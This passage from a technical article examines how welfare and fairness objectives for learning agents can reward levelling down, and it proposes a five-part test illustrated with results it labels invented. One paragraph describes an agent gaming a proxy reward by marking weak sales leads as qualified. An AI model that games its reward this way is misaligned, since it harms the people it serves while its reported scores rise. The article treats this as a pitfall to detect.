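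A very small offset reduces the bias but makes learning harder. Xu and colleagues' proof of steady improvement relies on a penalty for changing the policy, and part of that penalty grows as the offset shrinks. At α = 1, cutting the offset from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that part 100 times larger, so the guaranteed steps become much smaller. No single offset suits every problem, either. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) gives an example in which no fixed offset guarantees a good approximation to the core, a standard of fairness to groups as well as individuals.

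Another repair is to count the people with positive utility before multiplying utilities. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three people divide three items. The first two people want only item 1, and the third wants only items 2 and 3. One of the first two must get nothing they want, so every division has a Nash welfare of zero, even the one that wastes item 1 by giving all three items to the third person.

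*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) handles such cases in two steps. It finds the largest set of people who can all be above zero at once, then maximises the product of those people's returns. In the example, one of the first two people gets item 1 and the third gets the other items. The paper also proves that no other division dominates the result. A change that harmed nobody could not lift another person above zero, because the set was already as large as possible, or help anyone in the set, because their product was already as high as possible.

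This rule prevents levelling down but can require extreme sacrifices. It ranks (0.001, 0.001) above (9, 0) because two people are above zero instead of one. A learning agent might also misjudge whether a tiny return is positive, and that error alone could change its choice.

### When the formula is sound and the policy is not

The guarantee from monotonicity applies to the policy with the highest score, but training may find a different one. That policy may lack the guaranteed property even if its score is provably close to the highest. Caragiannis and colleagues warn that an algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum Nash welfare without preserving any of the properties they prove for the division that achieves the maximum.

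For example, suppose an algorithm guarantees at least half of the best geometric mean. Among P, Q = (5, 3) and R, Q has the highest, at 3.87. An outcome of (4, 1) has a geometric mean of 2, so it meets the guarantee, yet P would give the salesperson 5 more units without giving the accountant any less. Training can also fail much more badly, as it did for the DECAF baseline whose workers all earned nothing.

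The designer can find out whether the formula or the training is at fault by scoring a dominating policy with the training objective. If it scores higher than the learned policy, the formula was right and training failed to optimize it. If it scores lower, the formula rewards levelling down. If the scores are equal, the formula is flat in that region and doesn't distinguish between the two policies.

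### When the inputs don't measure how people fare

Suppose the company has two accountants with returns of 1 and 5, and the welfare function uses their average, 3. If the group's membership is fixed, harming one accountant without helping anybody lowers the average, so the function still rules out levelling down. But the average can hide a severe loss to one accountant, because it rises to 3.5 if the returns change to 0 and 7.

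If the average covers only active users, the function can even reward levelling down. When the accountant at 1 stops using the agent and falls to 0, the average among the remaining users rises from 3 to 5, although nobody has gained.

The efficiency guarantee from Tanji and colleagues also concerns group averages, here the average prediction error. A lender that corrects a mistaken approval reduces its prediction error, but the applicant loses a loan. Tanji and colleagues add that some methods lose the guarantee even for group averages, because they weight people by both their group and the correct answer in their case, so the objective is no longer a weighted sum of the groups' losses.

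Normalising returns can cause a more direct failure. If a designer divides each return by the highest return anyone gets, P becomes (1, 0.11) and R becomes (1, 1). Even the plain sum then ranks R above P. Dividing each person's return by a positive number that stays fixed doesn't have this effect.

In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) measure how far each group's accuracy falls short of the best accuracy found for that group. Their algorithm raises this benchmark whenever training finds a better result. If a group's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75 while its benchmark rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the shortfall grows from 12.5 to 16.7 percent, even though the group's accuracy has improved. A test for levelling down should therefore compare the original returns rather than the shortfalls.

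Proxy rewards are the hardest problem to detect because the recorded rewards can rise while people become worse off. Suppose the agent earns the salesperson's reward by marking leads as qualified, and it learns to mark weak ones. The recorded reward rises from 9 to 11, but the salesperson's well-being falls from 9 to 7 because of the hours wasted on hopeless calls. The accountant stays at 1. Every Pareto-monotone function of the recorded rewards rates this change as an improvement. The designer can discover the harm only with a measure that the agent wasn't trained on, such as completed sales or the salesperson's own assessment.

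### What an added parity rule does

Teams sometimes start with a monotone objective and later add a rule that results must be nearly equal. Such a rule, like a cap on the gap between results, can force the agent to give up a gain that would leave nobody worse off, so the original guarantee no longer holds for the full set of policies.

Caragiannis and colleagues studied how to divide items among people so that nobody envies another person's share once a single item is removed from it. They found that, under this constraint, another division could dominate the one with the highest total or the one with the highest minimum. They also note that the stricter requirement of no envy at all is easy to meet by giving nobody anything.

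In an artificial example from Balashankar and colleagues, the best classifier that is equally accurate for both groups is right 60 percent of the time for each. Another classifier is right 71 percent of the time for one group and 63 percent for the other. A second example has four groups, and no available classifier does better than chance for two of them. The gap between groups is then smallest when the classifier does no better than chance for the other two as well.

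A parity rule can also harm the people it covers through its effect on a larger system. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) tests pricing based on predictions of demand. A strong requirement for equal prediction loss lowered profit, consumer surplus and social welfare compared with no fairness requirement. These are totals, so some individual buyers may have gained. A mild rule to protect people from very high prices raised all three totals under one of the training methods.

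Penalties need the same caution as strict rules. With two people, subtracting 0.3 times the gap is safe when the objective is the mean, because the weight is below the limit of 0.5, but it is unsafe when the objective is the sum of logarithms. P scores 2.20 − 2.40 = −0.20 and R scores 0. The slope of the logarithm falls as the salesperson's return rises, and above a return of about 3.3 it is smaller than the penalty weight. The safe weights for a plain mean therefore don't carry over to a concave objective.

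Some additions are less likely to cause levelling down. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models a decision-maker who sets an acceptance threshold for each group. In this model, giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality can. Like Tanji and colleagues, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) considers only efficient options when reducing gaps, in this case environmental policies with a limited budget. It describes this as in line with "first do no harm", but moving from one efficient policy to another, such as from P to Q, can still harm someone.

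### A procedure for the test

The designer should first list everyone the agent affects, including people who have stopped using it, and choose a measure of each person's return that is independent of the training reward. The test then has five parts.

1. **Compare returns person by person.** The designer trains a second agent to maximise the plain sum and compares each person's return under the two agents. The comparison should also include other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent, agents trained on other objectives, and simple rules like taking turns. The sum-trained agent is only a reference point, because its training may have failed too.

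2. **Search for a dominating policy.** In a small, fully known environment, Mandal and Gan compute optimal policies from action frequencies, as Ju and colleagues do. A designer can adapt this method by requiring that nobody do worse than under the learned policy $\hat\pi$, and then maximising the total:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i J_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\hat\pi) \text{ for every person } i$$

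If the highest total is above the current one, the solution dominates the learned policy. Otherwise, no policy does. Suppose the agent has learned (4, 2) and could divide its time between P and Q. An even split gives (7, 2), so the agent is wasting 3 units of the salesperson's return. The calculation covers expected returns, but the designer should also look at individual runs, because an ex post objective can, by design, favour a policy with lower expected returns for everyone.

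In a larger environment, the designer can copy the agent and train the copy further on total return, with a heavy penalty whenever anyone falls below their current return. An improvement proves that the original agent was wasteful, but a better policy may still exist even if this training doesn't find one.

3. **Offer a purely harmful action.** The designer adds an action that cancels one unit of the salesperson's reward and has no other effect, along with a dummy action that does nothing. Both have to be available during training, since an agent's response to an unfamiliar action may mean little. A noisy agent will sometimes take either one. If it takes the harmful action much more often than the dummy, it has probably learned that harm raises its score. The test should include situations where the salesperson is far ahead, where somebody has zero, and where the gap is close to any limit.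 The designer should also offer an action that harms the accountant.

4. **Report the units lost per unit gained.** For each comparison, the designer divides the total losses by the total gains. If nobody gains, there is no finite rate, and the report should give the loss alone.

5. **Repeat the training.** Each repetition should start from a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. If one run in five goes wrong, five seeds will miss the problem about a third of the time, ten seeds about 11 percent of the time and twenty about 1 percent. The shaded bands in Xu and colleagues' learning curves don't answer this question, because they show the highest and lowest values in a moving window of training. Fan and colleagues average over 50 runs, which gives a steadier estimate, but an average can hide a group of failed runs.

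The designer must also decide in advance the smallest gain that matters. A result that shows no clear gain for the accountant is not evidence of levelling down if its margin of error includes a substantial gain.

### An example with invented results

The results below are invented. The shared agent can follow P or Q, divide its time between them, or waste any part of either person's return. Each row gives average returns over ten seeds, with 95 percent intervals. The last column shows how often the agent took the harmful action and the dummy action when both were available.

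| Training objective | Salesperson | Accountant | Dominating policy found | Score of agent | Score of dominating policy | Harmful / dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | None | 10.0 | – | 1% / 1% |
| Mean − 0.6 × gap | 3.1 ± 0.1 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | (5.0, 3.0) | 2.99 | 2.80 | 38% / 1% |
| Minimum | 4.0 ± 0.4 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | (5.0, 3.0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10% / 10% |
| Sum of logarithms, small updates | 5.4 ± 0.1 | 2.8 ± 0.1 | None | 2.72 | – | 1% / 1% |
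| Sum of logarithms, large updates | 4.0 ± 1.3 | 2.0 ± 0.7 | (7.0, 2.0) | 2.08 | 2.64 | 12% / 11% |

The agent with the gap penalty is levelling down. A comparison with the sum-trained agent alone would not reveal this, because the salesperson loses 5.9 units and the accountant gains 2, which looks like redistribution. But Q would give the accountant the same return and the salesperson 1.9 units more. The objective scores Q lower, and the agent often takes the harmful action, so better training would not help. The designer should reduce the penalty's weight to below 0.5 or replace the objective with a Pareto-monotone one.

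Under the minimum, the salesperson's return varies between seeds while the accountant's barely changes. The dominating policy has the same score as the learned one, and the agent takes the harmful action as often as the dummy. A flat region would produce this pattern. A small positive weight on the higher return would give the agent a reason to stop wasting the salesperson's time. The designer should repeat the test after adding it, because the weight's effect may be too small to stand out from the noise in training.

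With small updates, the agent trained on logarithms redistributes. The salesperson gets 3.6 units less than under the sum-trained agent, the accountant gets 1.8 more, and the search finds no dominating policy. Helping the accountant lowers the total from 10 to 8.2. The test can't settle whether it is acceptable for one person to lose two units for each unit another gains, which is a moral question. If the users reject that rate, the designer should check the scale and zero point, since a mistake in either can lead to large sacrifices for small gains. If both are right, α has to be below about 0.32 for the agent to stay at P.

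The last agent has the same objective but was trained with larger updates, and its average combines two different results. Six seeds reached about (5.4, 2.8), and the other four got stuck near (1.8, 0.9), where P would be better for both people. The objective scores the dominating policy higher, and the agent takes the harmful action hardly more often than the dummy. This is a training failure, so the designer should keep the formula and try smaller updates or more exploration. Replacing the logarithm with a gap penalty would be a mistake, even though the stuck runs have a smaller gap than the successful ones.

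All these diagnoses assume that the returns in the table measure how people fare. If the salesperson's recorded return is 5.4 but completed sales have fallen since the agent was introduced, the designer needs to correct the reward and retrain the agent before judging the welfare function.
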